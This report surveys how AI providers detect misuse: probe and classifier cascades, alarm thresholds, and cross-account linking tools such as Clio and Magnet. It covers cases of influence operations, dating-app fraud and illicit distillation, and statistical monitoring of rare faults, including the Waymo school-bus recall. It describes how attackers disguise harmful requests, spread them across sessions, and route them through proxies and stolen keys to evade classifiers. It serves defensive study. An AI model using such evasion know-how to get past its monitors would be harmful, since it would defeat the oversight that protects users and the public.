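Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs lets the probe settle clear cases in both directions. The system accepts requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and refers the rest to a language model.

The table compares two classifiers: the probe the team chose for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify. Recall is 100% minus the reported miss rate.

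| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Recall** | | |
| Short harmful requests | 91% | 91% |
| Harmful requests in very long texts | 97% | 94% |
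| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 74% | 86% |
| Harmful requests disguised by another model | 58% | 79% |

The probe roughly matches the language model on direct requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that combined the two, referring 8% of cases to Flash, made fewer weighted errors than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide, so small differences between methods mean little.

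Long texts were the main technical obstacle. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. The chosen probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which cut the misses to 3%. One related design missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

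The table also shows how the two stages' errors can be correlated. Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14.1% of harmless security questions, and the probe also flags a disproportionate share of those questions. A provider that assumed a 0.3% error rate for its second stage would get far more false alerts than it expected.

Google says the work informed probes that it now uses in Gemini. The study covers only cyber misuse, and only users' requests, not the model's answers. It also reports that its techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The Google paper measures recall on test sets but not the share of live traffic flagged, while the Anthropic paper does the reverse. The published figures are not enough to calculate either system's precision in real use.

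### Where to set the threshold

Each detector gives a conversation a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it flags the conversation. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless conversations. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the provider would accept to catch one more real case.

Google's team made this choice explicit when it set its threshold, weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate because real attacks are very rare. At the base rate in the invented example, these weights still make one missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms, because they apply to rates rather than to numbers of conversations. One percentage point of false positives is 100,000 conversations, while one percentage point of misses is a single conversation.

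The invented provider could use this ratio to decide whether to block everything stage one flags or wait for stage two. Blocking at stage one would stop about 10 more harmful conversations a day and refuse about 99,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 harmless conversations refused for each extra harmful one stopped. With Google's weights, the two options would be nearly equal. A provider worried about spam would surely wait for stage two, but one worried about a weapon capable of mass killing might block at stage one.

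The threshold for flagging also depends on whether a flag triggers an immediate block or a later review. An Anthropic risk report lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate safeguards. Blocking immediately can prevent irreversible harm, such as the release of dangerous instructions, but the system has to classify the exchange within moments, often before the conversation is complete. Later review happens after the user has received the answer, but it can use the whole conversation and what is known about the account.

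A mistaken refusal also does much less harm than a mistaken ban. If the provider refused all 1,085 conversations that remain after stage two, it would wrongly refuse about one harmless conversation in 10,000. If it closed the accounts on the same evidence, about 92% of the closures would be wrong. It makes sense to use the automated score to refuse individual answers but to require human review before closing an account. Providers can also set a lower threshold for review than for blocking, as long as reviewers have some way to rank the extra alerts.

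A milder response than refusal is to pass a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that does this when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, sending the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked from Fable 5 in this way, and acknowledged that it was turning away many legitimate users. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

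In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. A provider can achieve such a reduction by raising the threshold, which causes more misses, or by building a classifier that better separates requests it should flag from those it should not. Anthropic says it did the latter, and that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it does not report the classifier's recall before or after the change, so outsiders cannot check whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

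### When the text cannot settle intent

Better classifiers cannot remove all of these errors, because people with good and bad purposes can submit identical requests, and a score based on the text alone cannot separate them. Research that can serve both purposes is called "dual-use." For example, a study of how a virus evades the immune system may help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

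Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five such cases in biology. In two of them, researchers used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins that could lead to new medicines or to harmful agents. The classifier allowed most of this work, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to keep novices from information about known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

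Information beyond the text of an exchange can also reveal misuse that blocking alone would not. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. The research could have served vaccine development, and the researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

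Anthropic's remedy is to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and some data retention. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers.

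The argument about the limits of text is strong, but an institution's name cannot settle intent either. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists in its cases meant harm. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Screening by affiliation, like screening by classifier score, will therefore often flag innocent people. Trusted access also makes a false identity more valuable, and several of the operators in these cases already used false identities or resellers. Legitimate researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions may find it harder to prove who they are than an impostor with convincing documents. A provider that adopts trusted access will need to measure wrongful rejections as carefully as it measures false alarms from its classifiers.

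## Linking activity across conversations and accounts

When someone spreads a harmful project over many conversations that each look harmless, the provider has to link those conversations to detect it. If one operator runs nearly identical conversations through hundreds of accounts, their similarity can expose the network. If a single user collects different pieces of the project over several weeks, only the account's history connects them. The task is hardest when the pieces differ and also come through accounts that seem to belong to different people.

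### Grouping similar conversations

Anthropic's Clio looks for similar conversations. It first extracts attributes of each conversation, called "facets", such as its topic or language. Ordinary software can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes the others. Clio then converts one of the written facets, such as the topic, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two requests for advertisements about different products will have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

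The k-means algorithm next sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It gives each group a centre, then repeatedly assigns every conversation to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group, until the groups stop changing. A model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary. A large dataset produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy that lets an analyst start from a few dozen broad headings and work down. The analyst can colour the groups by growth rate, by how often the deployed model refused requests, or by scores from existing safety classifiers.

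This kind of grouping revealed the September 2024 spam network, which abused the free version of Claude. The Clio paper describes how an analyst might find such activity by opening the "Writing" heading, noticing a large group titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation) and sending it for review. Because many marketing staff write such text legitimately, the reviewer would need to check how many accounts contribute to the group and whether they use the same template.

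To test the grouping, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages on known topics. Clio assigned them to the correct broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can map topics, but it doesn't show what share of hidden networks an analyst would find. Real conversations probably also change subject more often than artificial ones written to fit a category. A run of 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the invented provider with 10 million conversations a day would pay about $4,900 to cover one day's traffic.

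Clio can also reveal errors in a provider's existing classifiers. Anthropic compared Clio's ratings of how concerning each group was with those of its own classifiers and found a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Groups that only Clio rated as concerning pointed to missed violations, such as the translation requests mentioned earlier. Groups that only the classifiers rated as concerning pointed to false alarms, including programming questions about networking or web scraping that the classifiers had mistaken for hacking attempts. Reviewers can use these disagreements to correct a whole class of mistakes at once. However, the comparison cannot reveal errors that both systems make, and they may share some because both judge the text of the same conversations.

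Anthropic used Clio in the months before the 2024 US election to examine groups of conversations about voting and politics. But if one user spreads a project across conversations on unrelated subjects, Clio will probably put them in different groups, and each group may look ordinary.

### Adding up what one user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that keeps a running list of what each user has obtained. Experts first write down the components each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. It ignores the user's words because people can easily invent a respectable reason for a request, whereas the outputs show what they received.

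The result for each session is a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each component of an attack. Suppose an attack needs five components. One session supplies the first and fourth, giving 10010, and a later session supplies the fourth and fifth, giving 00011. Magnet combines the rows by writing a one wherever either row has a one. This gives 10011, so the user has three of the five components. The provider chooses what fraction of the components triggers a flag. Repeated components don't raise the total, and harmless sessions can't lower it, although they would lower an average.

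Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model as the judge in each. They used real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and attack attempts they generated themselves.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Checks a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
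| Magnet | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall would have an F1 score of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

When the detector checked sessions one at a time, its flags were nearly always right, but it missed more than half of the attacks. The set was balanced, so if exactly half of the scenarios were harmful, the single-session detector caught about 75 of 168 attacks, compared with about 121 for the other cross-session detector and about 126 for Magnet. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions. Magnet's lead of about five attacks is too small to establish that it is better than the other cross-session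 detector.

A separate test on 100 attacks gives stronger support for Magnet's design. As Isak and Dressman made the users' histories more cluttered, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%. The recall of the detector that reads 20 messages fell from 59% to 43%, though not steadily. A detector with a small memory has to select the important messages early, whereas Magnet can keep every component it detects.

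The precision figures will not carry over to a real service, because harmful users are far rarer there than in a balanced test. The results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 6 of the 168 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At the same rates, on a service with a million users, 100 of them harmful, Magnet would flag 75 harmful users and about 36,000 innocent ones, a precision of about 0.2%. The actual false-positive rate could be different, since six errors are too few to estimate it well, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for most flags to be right.

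Magnet also never removes a component from a user's list, so over several years the list of an honest chemistry teacher or security specialist might come to include most of a dangerous set. The study did not test this problem. A provider could let old entries expire, but it would then miss some harmful projects that proceed slowly. It could also require a reviewer to read the sessions behind each entry before acting, if the provider still had those sessions.

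The tests covered only two kinds of attack, and Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. Clio doesn't have this restriction, so the two methods complement each other. Isak and Dressman also suggest using Magnet's approach to protect vulnerable users, by tracking signs of a growing crisis instead of attack components. That might help in cases like the suicide that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

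### Remembering the most suspicious requests

A "stateful" defence uses information from a user's earlier requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested one that stores the requests themselves. A small model scores every request for harm, and the system keeps up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring requests. A second model classifies the user as harmful or not based on these requests together.

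The researchers wanted a test in which AI help would make a real difference to an attacker. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that several capable models answered the same way, that safety-trained models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. For comparison, they based harmless requests on questions about similar subjects that leading models almost never refuse. The test is demanding because the subject alone doesn't reveal which users are harmful.

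They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A small safety classifier trained on examples of these attacks scored 0.76 on single requests and only 0.79 when it read the stored requests together. A larger general-purpose model improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The stored history seems to help mainly when the model is capable enough to recognise how the requests fit together.

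These figures cannot show whether the stored-request defence is better or worse than Magnet, because the studies used different data and F1, unlike AUC, depends on the share of harmful cases. When Brown and colleagues varied the mix of requests, precision fell as harmful requests became a smaller share of a harmful user's traffic, and false positives could rise considerably even with the stored history. Their defence works better than checking each request on its own but isn't accurate enough to justify blocking users automatically.

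The two designs also retain different data. A store of suspicious requests keeps the most sensitive things a person has typed, but a reviewer can read them and see whether the suspicion makes sense. Magnet's rows of ones and zeros reveal less, and the provider could keep them after deleting the conversations. However, a user who wanted to contest a ban would then have little to examine.

### Joining accounts that belong together

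Both studies assume that a provider can trace a person's activity to one user. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news. Each batch his program requested contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. He produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which averages three or four batches per account. A limit on each account's output could easily have missed the operation, but the repeated batch format was a distinctive pattern across the accounts.

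Isak and Dressman leave the problem of users with several accounts to future work, but they suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to change than an account name, including payment methods, devices and network addresses. Investigators can combine these with evidence of timing and behaviour.

| Type of link | What the accounts may share | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card or billing details | A family or small company pays for several people |
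| Infrastructure | Network addresses, proxies or web servers | A university or privacy service routes thousands of people through a few addresses |
| Timing | Creation dates, or activity in the same minutes | A class signs up during the same lesson |
| Behaviour | The same prompt template, output format or software | Many people copy a public template or use the same application |

A feature shared by two accounts is stronger evidence of a link if it is rare among unrelated accounts. Sending the same long prompt with the same odd spelling mistake is much stronger evidence than using the same common browser. The shared features should also be independent. Two accounts that share a time zone and a language may belong to different people in the same country, so those two features together should count as little more than one.

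Even a very accurate test for linking accounts produces errors when applied across many accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a billion would still create about 500 false links. These errors can spread when software follows every link. If Ana shares a card with Ben, and Ben shares an office network with Carla, the software will put Ana and Carla in the same group, although they have nothing in common. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring two independent links and by having someone inspect any connection that merges large groups.

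Anthropic says it uses account metadata and irregular activity to find accounts associated with proxy services, which pass other people's requests to Claude. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network. Acting against the whole network makes sense because an operator with thousands of accounts can easily replace a few. But it also makes a mistaken attribution more serious, because Anthropic may close many unrelated accounts at once.

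### Three investigations

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains the most useful published examples. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, calls it the company's most detailed account of such misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and says they are not typical. They are also successful investigations, so they cannot show how often the company misses a network or links the wrong accounts. A larger Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse has a similar limitation, because it includes only accounts that the company caught.

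In the first case, a single Claude account produced political articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced the operation to a digital advertising agency in France. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles within three minutes. Shared hosting is common and news sites often cover the same event, but neither explanation accounts for all the evidence, so the links are persuasive together.

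The operator had the same stories rewritten in opposite ideological directions for different audiences, so the sites did not appear to share an aim, and grouping the articles by political opinion would have been misleading. The strongest evidence also came from outside Claude. Anthropic says it can no longer observe influence operations once they go live and relies on public research and data from other platforms to follow them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though Anthropic found little sign that real readers engaged with them.

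In the second case, a China-based studio used Claude to run invented personas on more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them and about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange.

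Even a perfect conversation classifier could have let these messages through, because an honest companion app might produce the same ones. The fraud lay in what the apps told their customers. The studio also recruited real people for video calls and used other companies' models for different tasks, so Claude's logs recorded only part of the operation. Most of the accounts came through proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts. Those checks can find a suspicious network, but investigators still need other evidence to learn its purpose.

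The third case is an alleged campaign of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, and it is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to offer smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone covertly extracts a model's capabilities, without authorisation and on an industrial scale, to reproduce them in another model.

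Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba sent more than 151 million exchanges to Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, which a legitimate customer's software could also produce. Many requests concerned programming and other ordinary technical work. But to collect Claude's written reasoning, the operators' system inserted the same text into every request, so investigators could link the accounts by this shared behaviour.

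The infrastructure was more ambiguous evidence of who had sent the requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators could therefore use the shared proxies to identify the supplier of access, but not the customer behind a given request. An investigator who relied only on the network would have attributed all three companies' activity to one of them.

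Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its attribution needs more scrutiny than the spam case. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents the findings as Anthropic's allegations. The company describes the scale and method in some detail but says less about how it tied the operators to Alibaba. A repeated instruction is good evidence that the accounts ran the same system, but showing who controlled that system requires separate evidence, ideally evidence an outsider can check.

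### Innocent people inside a suspicious network

Someone other than the owner can also be using an account. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are credentials that let software use an account. In another case, attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks. In the provider's logs, all this activity appears under the key's legitimate owner. Banning the owner punishes the victim and may shut down a product that depends on the account. Cancelling the key and warning the owner would stop the attacker with less damage.

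Many people may also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If a system such as Magnet treated them as one user, it could combine harmless activity from several customers and detect an offence that none of them had committed. A provider that suspects resale should try to separate the customers before combining their activity.

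Some people may not know that they are using the provider's model. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic says this traffic passed through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and included sensitive information. If Anthropic is right, investigating those accounts would expose many private conversations from people who never agreed to its terms.

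A provider can respond to a suspicious link without banning the account. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and ban the accounts of those who don't. This gives innocent users a chance to keep their accounts, but it demands personal documents from people whom the provider may suspect only by association, and some users will have a good reason to refuse.

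A sensible rule for most cases is that a link justifies a review, but a ban requires evidence from the account's own activity. This rule does not work for a network like the spam accounts, where the case against each account rests on its connection to the others. Investigators then need much stronger evidence of the link.

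## Finding faults that show only across many deployments

Investigators have to combine records from many sites to find rare faults, because a rare fault may appear at any one site only once in several years. For example, a hypothetical program that summarises patients' records for doctors might leave out a drug allergy once in 100,000 uses. A hospital that used it 2,000 times a month would expect one omission every 50 months, or about four years. Across 500 such hospitals, investigators would expect ten omissions a month.

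Over a year, about 393 of the 500 hospitals would have no case, about 94 would have one and about 12 would have more than one. A doctor who noticed a missing allergy would probably correct it and think no more about it. Only someone with reports from all the hospitals would know that there had been about 120 cases.

### What a clean record proves

A hospital with no known omissions may be wrong to conclude that the program is safe. By the "rule of three", the highest plausible failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n, the 95% upper bound. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

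If one hospital uses the program 24,000 times in a year without a fault, the upper bound on the fault rate is 1 in 8,000, which is more than 12 times the true rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 uses without a fault, which would take twelve and a half years. The 500 hospitals together reach that number of uses in nine days.

The rule applies only to uses that somebody checked. If doctors compared a tenth of the summaries with the full records, n is a tenth as large and the upper bound is ten times as high.

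### Detecting a rise in the rate

Suppose something doubles the omission rate, so that the 500 hospitals have 20 cases a month instead of 10. A single month with 16 cases could be bad luck, but several such months in a row probably are not. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to add up this evidence as it arrives:

S = max(0, previous S + x ln(b/a) − (b − a))

Here x is the month's count, a is the normal monthly rate and b is the raised rate that the monitor should detect. If faults occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of x is (b/a)ˣ × e^−(b − a) times as likely at the raised rate as at the normal one. The amount added each month is the logarithm of that ratio, x ln(b/a) − (b − a), which is positive when the count fits the raised rate better and negative when it fits the normal rate better. The sum never drops below zero, so a long quiet period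 can't cancel out later evidence of a problem.

With a = 10 and b = 20, the sum rises only in months with at least 15 cases. The table shows five months in which the rate doubles after the third month. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 5.

| Month | Omissions | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 21 | +4.6 | 7.7, alarm |

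Neither of the last two months would have triggered the alarm on its own. After the change, the sum rises by about 3.9 a month on average, so the alarm comes in one to two months. For one hospital, where a is 0.02 and b is 0.04, the sum rises by less than 0.008 a month, so the alarm would take about 650 months, or 54 years.

A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The next table shows that the two change at different rates for the 500 hospitals. The last column uses a mathematical lower bound of eʰ months on the average time between false alarms, where h is the alarm level.

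| Alarm level | Time to reach it after the rate doubles | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 months | at least 20 months |
| 5 | 1.3 months | at least 148 months |
| 8 | 2.1 months | at least 2,981 months |

Raising the alarm level from 5 to 8 delays an alarm by less than a month and makes the guaranteed gap between false alarms 20 times as long. The longer gap matters to a provider that watches for many faults at once. A provider with 1,000 separate sums could have up to seven false alarms a month at a level of 5, but at most about one every three months at a level of 8. It might still choose the lower level for a fault that could kill someone.

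### Denominators

The formula assumes that usage stays constant. If another 500 hospitals buy the program, omissions will double and the sum will trigger an alarm, even though the program is no worse. The provider can prevent this by recalculating a and b each month from the number of uses.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use data from self-driving cars to show how much the denominator matters. They analysed 479 "disengagements", in which a test vehicle left autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

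| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, possibly chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, possibly chance |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Zoox had about a quarter as many and a rate seven times as high. Even the rates may not be comparable, because the companies may have tested on different routes. Disengagement counts also exclude dangerous moments when the vehicle stayed in autonomous mode.

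The same data show why the false-alarm figures above are optimistic. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that a Poisson distribution predicts, and Pony AI's had about three times. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. They conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress. If the hospitals' omissions were as irregular as Pony AI's disengagements, a month with 22 cases, which is enough by itself to trigger the alarm at 5, would be far more common. A provider should therefore use the variation in past counts to set its alarm level.

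The number of reports can change because reporting has changed, even if the fault has not. If a newspaper describes the missing allergies, doctors will look for them and report more of them. If doctors report only one omission in ten, the normal count is one a month instead of ten, and a doubled rate takes about 13 months to set off the alarm.

### Differences between sites

Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only some sites. Suppose 25 of the 500 hospitals store allergies in an unusual format, and a change in the program makes omissions five times as common there. Their expected count rises from 0.5 a month to 2.5, but the total for all 500 rises only from 10 to 12. The pooled sum would usually stay near zero, because 12 cases a month fit the normal rate of 10 better than the doubled rate of 20. A separate sum for the 25 hospitals, designed to detect a fivefold rise, would reach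 5 in about two and a half months.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring machine learning, reports that failures often occur in particular subsets. But a provider rarely knows in advance which grouping will matter. It could group hospitals by record format, language, size or model version, and each grouping adds statistics that can raise false alarms. A reasonable approach is to monitor groups that have a plausible technical reason to differ, and to search other groupings only after an alarm.

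### Updates and staged releases

An update to a shared model can change the system at every site on the same day. A million fault-free uses of the old version prove little about the new one, so the provider has to start counting again. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers treat each change as a repair with its own version number and compare failures before and after it. The same applies to a new prompt, tool or document collection, because any of these can alter the system's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

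In a staged release, the provider gives the update to a few sites first. Suppose an update makes omissions ten times as common. If the provider sends it to all 500 hospitals and updates the sum daily, the alarm comes after about one day and four omissions. With only 50 hospitals, the alarm takes about 11 days but still comes after about four omissions. The staged release mainly reduces the number of omissions after the alarm. If the provider needs two weeks to investigate and restore the old version, about 47 more omissions would occur after a full release but only about five after a staged one. The other 450 hospitals also provide a comparison group, which helps rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

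A short first stage catches only large problems. Two weeks at 50 hospitals gives 50,000 uses, and even if nobody finds an omission, the true rate could still be six times the normal one, by the rule of three. The first sites also need to resemble the rest. Hospitals that volunteer for early updates may have more technical staff and simpler records than the hospitals where the update will fail.

### Faults without an error message

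When the program leaves out an allergy, it produces no error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers often lack the correct answers to check live outputs against, so they watch for changes in the system's inputs or predictions instead. A change in the inputs is called "data drift".

Drift is a weak indicator of failure, because many shifts do no harm and some failures cause no detectable shift. Leest and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers a website will lose. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, the engineer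 should repair the pipeline. The engineer can tell which of these happened only by checking other information, such as the marketing calendar and the data pipeline's error logs.

The hardest change to detect is "concept drift", in which the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, if doctors revise the guidance on which drugs are safe to take together, advice that was correct last year may now be wrong, even though the patients are the same.

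A better indicator of the missing allergies would be an automatic comparison of each summary with the hospital's separate allergy list. Staff who checked 1,000 random summaries a month would find only about one omission every eight years. The provider could also run the same invented patients through the program every night at every site. These "sentinel" cases can reveal a sudden, large change after an update, but a few hundred would seldom reveal a fault as rare as 1 in 100,000.

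### Crash reports and the school-bus recall

The United States already pools reports about automated vehicles. Under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, named companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and it caused certain property damage or injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

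The order does not produce failure rates. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, and that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports.

The order also covers only crashes. When a vehicle operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the company filed the required report on 28 January 2026, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. But the order does not require a report when a vehicle illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so the regulator learned of that problem in another way.

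NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, in which a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA had a report of only one incident, but because Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, it judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

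In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how it found a software fault that led some vehicles to pass stopped school buses. The software already had features to keep a vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some vehicles then wrongly calculated that they were blocking a stopped school bus and moved off. Waymo's monitoring identified an event on 22 September that engineers later recognised as the first known case. In October, they analysed a rise in the rate at which vehicles passed stopped school buses and found the cause. No part had broken, so a monitor that counted error messages could have missed the fault.

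Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a special update and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It completed the repair 56 days after the first known case. At the rate NHTSA gives, the vehicles would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Outside evidence probably influenced the recall more than it influenced the discovery of the fault. Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. On 24 November, an NHTSA official sent Waymo an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking about 19 violations the district had documented (Topka, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, although the company had already finished the update.

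The district also reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update took 12 days to reach every vehicle, so anyone judging whether it worked needs to know which version each vehicle was running at the time.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Counting violations alone would have made this look like a return of the old fault, but the assistant's mistake needs a different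 remedy.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

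That is encouraging but hard to interpret. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police may not issue a citation for every violation. Estimating the violation rate also requires the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's vehicles met. If they had met 3,000 without a violation, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. Waymo's earlier claim that the update made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations depends on the same number. In the January case, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers' violation rate may be high.

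Other recalls show that a fleet's total mileage can be the wrong denominator for calculating a failure rate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Millions of miles on dry roads provide no evidence about this fault. In another case, Waymo restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo resumed freeway service only after it had begun to update the software. The restriction gave engineers time to find the cause while fewer vehicles were exposed to the problem.

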